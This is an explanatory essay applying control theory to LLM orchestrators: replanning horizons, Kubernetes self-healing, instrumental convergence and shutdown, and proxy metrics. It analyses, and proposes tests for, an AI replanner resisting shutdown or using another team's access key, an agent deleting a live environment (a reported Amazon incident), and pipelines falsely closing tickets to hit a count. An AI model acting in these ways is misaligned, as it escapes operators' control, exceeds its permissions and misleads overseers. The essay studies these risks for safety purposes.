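Remaking short plans every cycle does not always produce lasting pursuit. If the one-cycle planner stops counting the final excess, it minimizes only x² + u². It can't change x, so its best choice is u = 0. It still measures the backlog and makes an optimal plan every cycle, but it closes no extra tickets.

The missing term is a terminal cost, which stands in for everything that happens after the plan ends. The textbook works through a case in which leaving it out is worse, because the error grows by itself. Suppose customers who are kept waiting write again, so that the excess grows by 20% per cycle if the services do no extra work. With a weight of 1 on the work and a terminal weight of s, a one-cycle planner multiplies the excess each cycle by:

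1.2/(1 + s)

With s = 1, the excess shrinks to 60% of its size every cycle, but with s = 0.1 it grows by 9% per cycle despite constant replanning. *Teaching MPC* (2021) warns more generally that receding-horizon optimization "does not necessarily guarantee" stability.

In the original example, a planner that looks only one cycle ahead takes exactly the same actions as one with an unlimited horizon if its terminal cost has a weight of 1.618. This weakens the idea that a short horizon keeps a system short-sighted, because a single well-chosen number can account for all the costs beyond the horizon. An LLM orchestrator applies a rough terminal cost, without an explicit number, when it prefers plans that leave the job in good shape for the next cycle.

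### How closely an AI orchestrator fits

The resemblance between MPC and AI agents is partly deliberate. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* described part of AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed design for autonomous machines as effectively MPC. LLM-based orchestrators follow the same overall cycle, but most lack the parts of MPC that engineers' guarantees depend on.

| Step in MPC | Usual counterpart in an AI orchestrator | What is missing |
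|---|---|---|
| Measure the state | A monitor reads replies, logs and counts | Much of the state may go unmeasured |
| Predict with a model | An LLM estimates what each step will do | A model that engineers have tested and trust |
| Minimize a cost | An LLM judges which plan is better | A number to minimize |
| Find the best series of actions | An LLM writes one plan, or a few | Any guarantee that the plan is the best one, or possible at all |
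| Carry out the first action | Services often carry out several steps | Fresh information before each step |

*From Shadow to Light* (2025) makes the same point about robots and vehicles, warning that an LLM can propose a coherent plan that the machine cannot carry out, so something else has to check the plan first.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), Vyas and Mercangöz use a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, to check proposed actions. One LLM proposes an action, the twin simulates it, and a validator compares the result with the plant's limits. If the action fails, another LLM rewrites the prompt to explain the problem and the cycle repeats. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a cautious backup program or a person takes over. In 180 randomly generated fault-recovery problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path within five corrections. The same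 design held a small laboratory heater near its target temperature about as well as a conventional controller.

Researchers have also added the missing cost function. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM proposes several series of actions for a weight on a spring, and a formula selects the one with the lowest cost. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) adapts a form of MPC to tasks described in words, using language models both to predict the outcomes and to choose the action. This method is closer to an ordinary orchestrator, but no independent formula catches prediction errors, which can lead the models to choose the wrong action.

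Planners also differ in how much they commit to. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts a conservative planner, which plans only as far as its observations support, with one that writes a complete plan to the goal. The SAP orchestrator is closer to the complete planner because it graphs the whole job before starting.

Because of these differences, an orchestrator may choose poor actions or never reach its target. It can still pursue that target over many cycles, which requires only a stable reference, a usable measurement and plans that tend to reduce the error.

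### Receding and shrinking horizons

For a task with a fixed deadline, a controller can use a shrinking horizon instead of a receding one. It plans only as far as the deadline, so each plan is one step shorter than the last.

Suppose the pipeline has three cycles to reduce an excess of 80. It plans three cycles ahead, then two, then one, and the excess falls to 31, 12 and 6 before it stops. If nothing unexpected happens, it follows its first plan exactly, because the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal as long as the end point stays the same. A planner with a receding horizon, which always plans three cycles ahead, would reach 31, 12 and 5 and keep going. If the manager reopened 100 tickets in the fourth cycle, only the receding-horizon planner would respond.

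*A software framework for embedded nonlinear model predictive control* (2018) notes that a system with a constant horizon gets ever closer to its set point, while a shrinking horizon can bring it there in finite time.

Many tasks that look bounded lack the shrinking horizon a bounded task should have. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a checkable test of completion. "Reduce the backlog to 200 by Friday" meets that definition and has a deadline, while "Reduce the backlog to 200" has an end state but no deadline. *Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019) describes the control engineering method that matches this second case, variable-horizon MPC, in which the controller chooses the length of the plan by weighing the time needed to reach the target against the effort. Such a system stops when it succeeds, but if the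 target is unreachable, as with the lawyer's nonexistent ruling, the completion test will never stop it. "Keep the backlog at 200" has neither an end state nor a deadline, so its horizon recedes for as long as the system runs.

The redrawn pipeline from Drexler's design has a shrinking horizon because its work ends on Friday, but the automatic renewal service starts a new one every week.

Some systems have limits that a new plan can't reset. *Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) describes an office assistant that combines simple skills through rapid planning and replanning. The assistant could call each skill only a limited number of times per user session, however often it replanned, partly because repeated credit checks could lower the user's credit score.

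### Plans that keep putting off the hard part

A receding horizon can also keep a system from reaching its goal. The faulty product update adds 10 tickets every cycle. Suppose tracing the fault takes as much work as answering 50 tickets. The repair would prevent that many tickets in five cycles, but at most 30 within a three-cycle plan. Every plan leaves the repair out, so the fault remains.

Requiring the repair may not help. Suppose the company requires every five-day plan to include it. Whenever the services trace the fault, 50 other tickets go unanswered. If they do this on the first day, most of those tickets stay in the queue for the rest of the plan, so doing it on the last day keeps the queue shortest over the five days. Monday's plan schedules the repair for Friday. Tuesday's plan runs until the following Monday and schedules it for then. The services only ever carry out the first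 day of a plan, so the repair is postponed perpetually, even though every plan includes it.

If the postponed work has a deadline, the planner may start too late to meet it. Suppose 500 tickets are due by Friday evening, the services can answer 150 a day, and each plan covers three days. The plans made on Monday and Tuesday don't reach Friday, so nothing in them requires starting on the tickets. Wednesday's plan is the first to include the deadline, and by then the services can answer only 450 of the tickets in time.

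Engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) defines it as a guarantee that if the controller can solve its planning problem now, it can also solve the later ones. Engineers usually ensure this by requiring each plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states in which the controller can always keep the system without breaking a constraint. The controller then always has a workable next plan, made up of the unused part of the old one plus one more safe step. This argument requires an accurate model and fixed constraints.

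For the 500 tickets, a suitable rule is that every plan must end with no more tickets unanswered than the services can answer in the days left. Tuesday's plan ends on Thursday evening, when one working day remains, so at least 350 tickets must be answered by then. The services can answer only 300 on Wednesday and Thursday, so they have to start on Tuesday.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to inspection robots that must visit the same places several times, in *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows*. The controller can't tell which visits remain from the robot's position and the time alone, so it needs a compact record of completed visits. It accepts a short plan only if the robot can still meet every remaining deadline from where the plan ends. In one simulation, a drone adopted a ten-step plan at step 6 that left one measurement unfinished,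 and the certified continuation completed that measurement at step 22, its deadline. The planning horizon moves forward with each new plan until it reaches the end of the mission, then shortens.

In a second simulation, all 12 patrols with this method met every deadline, and so did all 12 with a simpler filter that checked only for safety. The evidence for the method is therefore its mathematical guarantee, not a better record of meeting deadlines. The full method kept the guarantee in all eight patrols that began with one, and the safety filter kept it in three.

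Other designs add different conditions. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012) uses an "energy" function to measure how far the system is from meeting its goal, and constrains each new plan by the energy along the previous one. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) replace the terminal set with a heavily weighted tail on each plan. They prove that, with a large enough weight, this works from any starting state from which the controller can get close to the target within its horizon.

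An LLM orchestrator seldom has any of these protections. The risk is greater if it plans from summaries, since a summary may include the repair but omit that the last nine plans postponed it. A designer who wants a long job finished should store each obligation and its date outside the plan.

### Experiments with and without replanning

*AEROS* (2026), which describes a control system for robots, gives the clearest comparison of language-model systems. In 30% of cases, a misalignment disrupted the robot's work. The robot succeeded in 70 of 100 trials with a single fixed plan, and in all 100 when it made a new plan after every step. Replanning required five calls to the planner instead of one, and the average number of steps rose from 3.7 to 4.4. The fixed plan's success rate is just the share of cases without a misalignment, so the test mainly shows that replanning can overcome a fault that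 the system is able to detect and repair.

Less tidy tests also support replanning. In *LookPlanGraph* (2025), planners that never updated their plans succeeded less than half the time in simulated environments that changed as they worked. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that one round of replanning after exploring a website substantially improved agents' success, even though the new plans looked less like human ones. For plans in ordinary English, the share of steps that perfectly matched a human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

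The quality of the feedback also matters. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested a system that turns written instructions into controllers for machines. The full version, with early checks and detailed feedback for the replanner, succeeded in 76% to 88% of tasks, depending on the model. Removing the early checks lowered GPT-5's success rate by 14 percentage points, and giving the replanner simpler feedback lowered it for all three models.

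*When Tools Fail* distinguishes replanning from retrying. Nine models, given instructions that warned them about failures, recovered from 81% of temporary faults that produced an error message, where they only had to call the tool again. When the fault was permanent and they had to find another route or stop, they recovered from 38%. If the tool returned a plausible but wrong answer instead of an error, recovery fell to about 28% for temporary faults and 18% for permanent ones. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of 18 percentage points in success on undisturbed tasks, but only 5 points in recovery. The models kept acting, but they were much worse at finding a new path to the goal than at retrying.

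Replanning too often can make an agent perform worse. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters play a survival game and search a partly hidden network of locations. They compared never planning, planning before every action, and planning at fixed intervals. An intermediate interval worked best in both environments. In the network search, the agent that planned before every action retraced its steps most often, perhaps because each new plan partly undid the last.

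Paglieri and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide when to plan. It slightly outscored the untrained larger model in the survival game while producing 85% fewer tokens, although training may account for much of that advantage. An AI judge found that the smaller model successfully completed 20% of its plans and appropriately abandoned 41%. Its progress therefore depended on a series of plans, most of which it never finished.

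Replanning also takes time. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) found that the text an LLM must read grows with every cycle and every additional agent, until new plans arrive too late. Their controller decides whether to replan and sets a budget for each call. It reduced the tokens per call by 62–92%, and the share of calls that missed their time limits fell from 86–100% to 5–50%. The robots in these tests were already completing nearly all their tasks, so the results provide little evidence about success on harder ones.

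### Signs of persistent pursuit

A company that believes its orchestrator performs only bounded tasks can test this most directly by waiting until the orchestrator reports a task complete, then reopening 100 tickets without submitting a new request. A bounded planner will do nothing. If the system goes back to work, the company should find out what restarted it. An employee who resubmits the task every morning is part of the loop, so the pursuit will end if the employee stops, whereas a timer or another AI service can keep it going without human involvement.

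A second test is to present the same problem at different distances from the deadline. A planner with a shrinking horizon removes 62% of the excess with three cycles left, 60% with two and 50% with one, while a planner with a receding horizon removes 62% every time. Differences this small would be hard to detect in an LLM's behavior, so a larger decision makes a better test. Tracing the product fault takes five cycles to become worthwhile. If the orchestrator starts tracing it two cycles before its work is due to end, it may be planning for a future beyond its task. It may also have learned in training that good work includes fixing the cause of a problem, so one such choice would not be conclusive.

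The company should also add up the time, money and calls to services across all the plans, since the total can keep growing while every plan stays within its budget. Finally, it could repeat the test of replacing the planning model, this time also erasing the planner's notes. If the count still returns to 200, the target must be stored somewhere else, such as a settings file or the renewal service, and the company would have to change that part to make the system stop.

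## Self-healing infrastructure and self-preservation without a motive

Engineers who run large websites often have to work out which part of a system they can use to stop it, because their software restarts anything that fails. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, is the most widely used example. It replaces its own broken parts, including the programs that do the replacing. It contains no AI, so it is a good case for asking whether a system can preserve itself without a motive.

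### How a reconciliation controller works

An engineer who wants three copies of a web server declares that number to Kubernetes. A reconciliation controller then repeatedly compares the declared state with the actual state and acts to remove any difference.

The controller counts Pods. A Pod is one or more containers (packaged programs) that run together on one machine. The declaration, called a ReplicaSet, holds the desired number of Pods, a label identifying which Pods to count, and a template for making new ones. If r is the declared number and y is the number counted, the controller creates r − y Pods, or deletes the surplus if the result is negative. This is the proportional rule with a gain of 1, so the controller tries to remove the whole error in one step.

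The Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet* gives an example in which three web server Pods are running and someone manually creates two more with the same label. The controller takes charge of the new Pods and immediately terminates them, because five Pods exceed its target of three.

Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares these loops to a thermostat, with the declaration as the temperature setting and the observed state as the room temperature. The comparison describes the feedback accurately but omits two differences. First, a thermostat controls a room's temperature and leaves maintenance of the furnace to the owner, while a ReplicaSet controls the number of working parts, so it repairs the system as part of its ordinary operation. Second, some Kubernetes controllers handle work that ends. A declaration called a Job specifies a task to be completed once, and its controller marks the Job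 as finished when the work is done.

Each repair requires several components. The controller sends a request for a new Pod to the API server, the central program that holds the declarations. Other components assign the Pod to a machine, and a program on that machine called the kubelet runs it.

### Killing a worker, the controller and the declaration

If an engineer stops one web server's container, the kubelet restarts it. If she deletes the whole Pod, the controller counts two Pods and creates a third. Kubernetes replaces Pods that disappear "for any reason", so a deliberate deletion has the same result as a power failure. To examine a faulty web server, she can change its Pod's label. The controller then stops counting that Pod and creates another, while the faulty one keeps running.

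The controller runs inside a program called the controller manager. If she kills that program, the web servers keep running and the kubelets still restart crashed containers, but nothing replaces a deleted Pod. The interruption is usually short. In a common installation method, described in Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026), the kubelet starts the controller manager from a file on its own machine and restarts it after a failure. Clusters built for high availability also keep spare copies. The active copy holds a lease, a record that it must keep renewing, and Kubernetes' *Coordinated Leader Election* describes how the other copies watch the lease to identify the active one. The new controller needs no record of what happened while the old one was down, because it counts the Pods again.

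The kubelet needs a supervisor too. Kubernetes' *Create static Pods* describes it running as a background service on Linux, which engineers can configure to restart it. Someone still has to supply the machine and its electricity, so automatic repair eventually depends on things that no controller maintains.

The API server holds only a copy of the controller manager's record, so the engineer can't remove the controller manager there. If she deletes the copy, the kubelet creates another and the program keeps running. She can stop the program by moving the original file to a different directory. In the documentation's demonstration, a small web server is gone 20 seconds after its file is moved, and it returns after the file is put back.

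Deleting the ReplicaSet ends the replacements, and by default Kubernetes deletes the Pods as well.

| What the engineer does | What happens | Is the web server gone for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a container | The kubelet restarts it | No |
| Deletes a Pod | The controller orders a new one | No |
| Kills the controller manager | The kubelet restarts it, or a spare takes over | No |
| Moves the controller manager's file, with no spare running | Web servers keep running, but nothing replaces a deleted Pod | Only after every Pod is lost |
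| Changes the declared number to 0 | The controller deletes all three Pods | Yes |
| Deletes the ReplicaSet | Kubernetes deletes its Pods | Yes |
| Deletes the ReplicaSet but keeps its Pods | The Pods keep running without replacements | Only after every Pod is lost |

Engineers usually write a higher-level declaration called a Deployment, whose controller creates the ReplicaSets. If the engineer deletes only the ReplicaSet, the controller makes another, so she has to delete the Deployment instead.

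Kubernetes therefore keeps replacing the web server as long as a declaration calls for it. This can frustrate someone who tries to remove the server without changing the declaration, and a control loop that automatically reverses manual changes can conflict with its operators. But nothing in Kubernetes stops an authorized engineer from changing the declaration. If she sets the number of web servers to zero, the controller deletes all three healthy servers through the same process it used to replace a broken one.

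### Why almost any goal seems to favor staying on

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts that capable planners will behave differently, because a wide range of goals gives an AI system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an earlier version of the argument in 2008. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the reasoning this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead." *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that designers don't have to program a drive to survive, because a disabled system makes no further progress toward almost any goal.

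*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the argument as a comparison between two policies. A planner's criterion favors continued operation if:

V(continue) > V(stop)

V is the value of a policy's expected consequences, including its costs, by the planner's own criterion. In the support pipeline, suppose the backlog stands at 200, 100 tickets arrive every day, and the planner looks three days ahead. It counts a cost of 1 for each excess ticket on each day. If the pipeline keeps running, the excess stays at zero. If the company switches it off and nobody answers the tickets, the cost is:

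100 + 200 + 300 = 600

If employees take over and answer 80 tickets a day, the excess is 20, then 40, then 60, for a total of 120. If a second pipeline takes over and does the job equally well, the total is zero, and the planner's objective doesn't favor keeping the planner running. The incentive to keep running therefore depends on what would happen to the tickets if the planner stopped.

Even with a cost of 600, a preference for continuing is not enough to make a system resist shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the system would also need a policy of acting on the preference and an available action that affects the shutdown.

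*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. If the pipeline's instructions are to hold the backlog at 200 and to stop whenever the manager asks, staying on after such a request helps with the first instruction but violates the second. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also disputes how general the thesis is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that randomly chosen desires bias an agent toward certain choices without guaranteeing them, though he does find biases toward preserving its desires and keeping its options open.

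*The Veto Variable* avoids this objection by considering only goals that require a period of continued operation, so shutting the system down early reduces its success by definition. The argument is sound but covers fewer goals than it may appear to. It applies to "keep this pipeline answering tickets" but not to "keep the backlog at 200", which requires only that somebody answers the tickets.

The argument also assumes that the planner can predict the effects of its own shutdown. A Kubernetes controller doesn't predict this, and neither does the pipeline's fixed formula, which includes the number of tickets but nothing about the machine it runs on. But if an LLM replanner finds a notice about its shutdown among the documents it reads, it can account for the shutdown in its plans as it would for any other obstacle.

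### Drexler's tropisms

Drexler accepts that systems of AI services would show tendencies toward self-preservation and the other goals Bostrom lists. He calls them tropisms, the biological term for built-in directional responses such as a plant's growth toward light. In his account, these tendencies come from local incentives, and no agent has to plan them.

Self-driving cars avoid crashes because a car that crashes is a bad product. Missiles are an exception, since their task requires them to destroy themselves. More generally, software avoids being scrapped by being useful and not disrupting its own operation. It obtains computers and money by providing services that people pay for, though Drexler notes that it can also obtain them through theft and fraud.

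He makes a similar argument about protecting a system's goals. Companies use security services to prevent tampering with their software, but these services are largely separate from the software they protect, and they let the owner upgrade or replace it. An agent protecting its own goals would have reason to block the upgrade.

Drexler points out that the global economy already pursues every goal on Bostrom's list. He compares calling this the work of a "superintelligent will" to attributing a will to an ecosystem. He thinks this perspective may be useful, but he doesn't consider such systems equivalent to an agent with a will. He also rejects the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into a willful agent to pursue these goals more effectively. He calls this reasoning essentially circular, because the system would already need something like a will to make the change.

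Kubernetes is strong evidence that a system can preserve itself without a motive. It can survive the loss of almost any part, but none of its components predicts the end of the system or compares that outcome with another. It survives because its engineers wrote controllers to handle particular failures.

The distinction offers less reassurance that people can easily stop a system. If an engineer deletes Pods, the controller will replace them, whether or not it has a motive for keeping them running. Drexler's comparison with an economy also fits a loose collection of services better than it fits an orchestrator, in which one model may read all the results and write the next plan.

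### What a motive would add

A reconciliation controller maintains only the items on its list, using only the methods in its code. According to the Kubernetes summary of self-healing, the system restarts failed containers, replaces lost Pods, reattaches storage and directs traffic away from broken Pods, but someone has to fix errors inside an application separately. If the company stops paying for its computers, no controller will contact anyone to get the payments restarted.

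A replanner might. Suppose the company runs three copies of its ticket-answering service in a ReplicaSet, with an LLM replanner that tries to hold the backlog at 200. The company's contract for the AI model expires on Friday. After that, the controller can keep three containers running, but they will have no model to write the replies. A replanner that reads about the expiry on Wednesday could do several things:

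- ask the finance department to renew the contract;
- move the answering service to a cheaper model that the company already pays for;
- find another team's access key in a shared folder and use that team's account.

Nobody listed the contract as something to defend or specified any of these ways of defending it. A conscientious employee would ask for a renewal, but the company would probably have forbidden using another team's key if anyone had thought of it.

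But neither response requires a motive to survive. The replanner might do the same if the expiring contract were for the ticket database, because losing either would prevent it from reaching the target. Its actions would look like self-preservation when the threatened component was the model it runs on. The company may not find this reassuring, since a replanner that takes another team's key to protect the backlog does as much damage as one that takes it to protect itself.

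A separate motive for self-preservation would change the system's behavior when staying in operation no longer helped clear the backlog. If an equally good replacement were available, a replanner whose only goal was to resolve tickets would let it take over, while one that had also acquired the goal of staying in operation would still try to keep running.

### AI agents that repair infrastructure

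Companies and researchers have begun to use LLM agents for infrastructure repair, but most of these agents have little power to change anything. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classified 22 systems by what each had done in tests. Fourteen gave advice, and six could choose what to investigate but could not change the service. Only two could make changes on their own.

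One of the two, Nissist, carries out steps from troubleshooting guides when it has a tool for them and passes the rest to an engineer. The evidence for it comes from a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its changes if they make matters worse, but its developers tested it only on benchmarks. Neither has a controlled comparison from a live service. Zhao and colleagues found only one such comparison, for Narya, an older system without a language model that moved programs off computers that were likely to fail. Its developers measured the results over 15 months, which was practical because Narya was permitted to take only a few kinds of action.

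Other designs are similarly cautious. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes that reads live data but cannot change the system. The paper recommends requiring separate authorization before an agent may even propose commands. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that handles known failures with fixed rules and uses LLM agents only when the diagnosis depends on context. A policy check then determines whether a person must approve the repair.

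Benchmarks give agents more freedom. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) broke live test systems in 90 ways and asked agents to diagnose and fix the failures. The agents fixed between 40% and 79% of them, depending on the agent and model. When their diagnosis was wrong, they still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, partly because they noticed the fault remained and tried something else. Without added distractions, STRATUS, one of the agents, averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. The agents kept pursuing the same goal by changing their methods, which a Kubernetes controller cannot do.

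Such freedom also permits fixes that the designers did not intend. Clark and colleagues note that in two earlier benchmarks, an agent can find the program that causes the faults and disable it, so in their own benchmark they hid that program from the agent. Disabling it would remove a threat to the agent's target in a way the designers had not listed, although in a real data center this might be exactly the right repair.

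Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested something closer to continuous operation. They started an agent every 120 seconds and stopped it after at most 110 seconds, while about 60 faults occurred over an hour. Each run was a new process that kept only a folder of notes from the previous one. Tian and colleagues thus ran the agents as bounded services inside an external loop.

The results were poor. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. One system left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. As the faults accumulated, the agents mostly wrote more incident reports. Tian and colleagues used two models on a budget of less than $8 per run, so stronger models may do much better. The same basic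 agent also handled some faults completely when there were only five or ten.

None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, but some often made changes outside the affected part of the system. For one agent, 35% of its changes were outside it. This is mild evidence that the agents' mistakes came from poor targeting rather than from seeking power, though they had little to gain from breaking the rules in this benchmark.

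The best-known incident outside a benchmark is disputed. Four people told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder, that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon denies that AI caused the problem and blames a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking tool in one region. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a wider "trend of incidents" at Amazon originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone later deleted the reference.

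If the Financial Times account is right, the agent treated the environment as something it could discard to make a repair. That is dangerous, but it is nearly the opposite of self-preservation.

### A test for self-preservation

The benchmarks don't test whether any of these agents would protect themselves, because the faults were in the applications, not the agents. An engineer could test this in the support pipeline by announcing that the company will switch off the replanner on Friday and varying the plan for handling tickets after that. The replanner would need some harmless way to interfere, such as a dummy scheduling tool that appears to postpone the shutdown.

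As before, the loss from stopping the replanner is 600 if nobody takes over, 120 if the employees do, and zero if an equally good second pipeline does. If the replanner interferes only to keep the backlog down, it should interfere less as the loss shrinks and not at all when the loss is zero. The engineer should first let the replanner monitor the second pipeline handling the queue for a week, because a replanner that predicts worse results from its replacement has a reason to keep running that is unrelated to survival.

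She could also threaten a different component, such as the ticket counter, after setting up the test so that losing it would harm the backlog as much as losing the replanner. If the replanner protects the counter as vigorously as it protects itself, it is probably just repairing the system.

The most revealing task may be one that ends in shutdown, such as when the pipeline has to close the last tickets in an old queue and then switch itself off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training could teach a system to value progress toward shutdown in itself. The system may then stay on to keep making progress, and so never finish. A replanner that repeatedly found one more preparation to make might have this fault, or it might just be thorough.

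Kubernetes shows that repairing a component even when its loss would not hurt the task is not enough to prove self-preservation. If someone kills the active controller manager, a spare can take over its work, yet the kubelet still restarts the old one. By the ticket test alone, this would count as self-preservation. The engineer therefore also has to block the usual method of repair and see whether the system finds another. When she moves the controller manager's file, the kubelet does not look for another copy. If a replanner with an equally good replacement loses access to the scheduling tool and finds another way to keep running, neither the backlog nor a built-in repair rule explains its behavior.

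## Whether the loop pursues the outcome or the measurement

The support pipeline can bring its count of open tickets back to 200 without helping any customers. If the count is 300, the services could solve 100 tickets, mark 100 as closed without solving them, or move 100 into a folder that the counting service doesn't read. The planner receives the same number in each case, but only solving the tickets reduces the number of customers with a problem.

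AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. To find out whether its pipeline would do this, the company needs to know whether the loop keeps the number of customers' unsolved problems near 200 or only the recorded count. A psychological theory with roots in control engineering includes an experiment to answer this kind of question.

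### Perceptual control theory

In the 1950s William T. Powers began applying the methods of control engineering to people and animals. His approach, which became known as perceptual control theory, holds that a control system acts to keep its perception near a reference and varies its visible actions to counter disturbances. A perception here is any signal from a sensor, conscious or not. On a hilly road, a cruise control constantly changes the throttle while the speed barely changes. Someone who studied only the throttle would see a complicated response to hills and wind.

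Engineers often say that a machine controls its output, whereas Powers emphasized its input. The difference matters when a sensor gives a misleading reading. In one house, the ovens warmed the thermostat, so the study stayed cold.

Powers arranged the loops in a hierarchy, in which a higher loop acts by setting the reference for a lower one. When a car drifts toward the edge of its lane, the driver's loop for the car's position sets a new target angle for the steering wheel. A lower loop reaches that angle by setting new target positions for the arms, and still lower loops adjust the muscles.

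A company's managers similarly want satisfied customers, so they set a target of 200 open tickets, which the planner turns into a number of tickets for the services to close. In Powers's scheme, the top loop would keep checking whether customers were satisfied and change the target if they were not. The pipeline has no such loop, so nothing corrects the target when the count stops reflecting customers' experience. Even the manager who reopens tickets raises the count without changing the target, so the pipeline lowers the count again.

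In a machine, an engineer can usually look up the reference. In an animal nobody can, so Powers proposed inferring it with the test for the controlled variable:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb it gently, and work out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Measure how far it actually moves. If it moves much less, and the system's own actions account for the difference, the guess may be right.
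4. Repeat with other disturbances and similar variables until only one guess fits.

The theory's best-known evidence comes from tracking experiments, in which a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target. Powers's model uses the same proportional rule. The perception is the distance between the cursor and the target, and the cursor's speed is the gain times the error. The model uses positions from a fraction of a second earlier to allow for the person's reaction time. Its simulated cursor differs from the real one by no more than about 4% of the full range of movement. The experimenters already knew the reference because they had told participants to follow the target. The result supports the idea that people control perceptions in simple tasks, but it doesn't test the hierarchy because the model has only one loop.

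Critics of perceptual control theory have mostly objected that it leaves too much out. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) cites a comparison with active inference, a theory in which the brain acts to make its own predictions come true. Unlike active inference, perceptual control theory doesn't include control that anticipates disturbances. *PCT and Beyond* (2016), which builds on Powers's ideas, argues that his followers treated perception as a fairly simple series of transformations and overlooked generative models, which interpret a sight or sound by simulating what could have produced it.

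Both objections apply to an AI orchestrator, because the pipeline forecasts arrivals and an LLM monitor has to interpret what customers write. They weaken the theory more than the test, which depends on whether a variable stays steady, not on how the system keeps it steady.

### Disturbing the backlog

To use the test on the support pipeline, an engineer needs disturbances that move the count and the number of unsolved problems by different amounts. Suppose both start at 200:

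| Disturbance | If the loop controls the count | If the loop controls unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| She hides 50 open tickets from the counting service | It closes fewer tickets until the count is back at 200 | It keeps working on the hidden tickets, and the count stays near 150 |
| She adds 50 copies of tickets that the services have already solved | It closes about 50 extra tickets | It does no extra work for customers, though it may delete the copies |
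| Fifty customers report a new fault by phone, and nobody opens tickets | It does nothing | It solves 50 extra problems |

The original pipeline, with 100 arrivals per cycle and k = 0.5, controls the count. When the engineer hides 50 tickets, the count drops from 200 to 150, so the planner closes 75 tickets instead of 100. The count then rises to 175, then to about 188, and approaches 200 again. The loop restores the count by letting the number of tickets actually open grow from 200 to 225, then 238, and towards 250.

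The engineer could have predicted this from the formula, which contains only the count. Wang and colleagues derive a general version of this from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which limits how well a regulator can work if it has fewer possible states than its surroundings. If an agent cannot represent a distinction internally, the distinction cannot affect what it does. A planner that receives only a total cannot respond to the difference between a solved ticket and an abandoned one.

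The test is more useful for an LLM replanner because the replanner may read the count, the tickets themselves and the complaints, and could keep any of these steady.

### How stronger feedback widens the gap

A pipeline that controls the ticket count will still solve customers' problems as long as that is the easiest way to reduce the count. It will start closing unsolved tickets when that becomes easier.

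Suppose the services can solve up to 120 tickets per cycle at low cost. Beyond that they would need a slow, expensive model, so closing a ticket without solving it is cheaper. Customers whose tickets are closed this way don't write again. With 100 new tickets arriving per cycle, the services can lower the number of open tickets by 20 per cycle by solving them. The manager then reopens 100 unsolved tickets, and the count rises to 300.

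With k = 0.5, the planner orders 150 closures in the first cycle, so the services solve 120 and falsely close 30. In the next cycle it orders 125, and they falsely close 5. After that, honest work is enough. Other gains give different results:

| Gain (k) | Excess left after three cycles | False closures | Unsolved problems once the count is back at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42 | 5 | 205 |
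| 0.5 | 13 | 35 | 235 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 280 |

The strongest loop has the best record on the company's dashboard but leaves the most customers without help. If those customers wrote again, the count would include their messages as new tickets, so the gap between the recorded and actual results depends on their not writing back.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses a general account of this process, the proxy compression hypothesis. An evaluation compresses a rich goal into a limited signal, and optimization then amplifies the signal's mistakes, so initially rare errors become common. Compression alone doesn't guarantee reward hacking, because a single number can sometimes rank the possible results perfectly. A mistake in the signal does harm when an optimizer can exploit it.

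Adding a second metric may not help. If the company also tracks how long each ticket takes to close, closing unresolved tickets improves both numbers. Counting reopened tickets catches the customers who complain but misses those who give up, and it gives the services a reason to make reopening difficult. The second metric has to measure something that closing an unresolved ticket doesn't change, such as whether customers say their problem is solved when someone phones to ask.

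An audit of this kind needn't cover every ticket. Suppose auditors check a share p of closures and add F tickets to the planner's count for every false one they find. On average, a false closure then changes the count by:

−1 + pF

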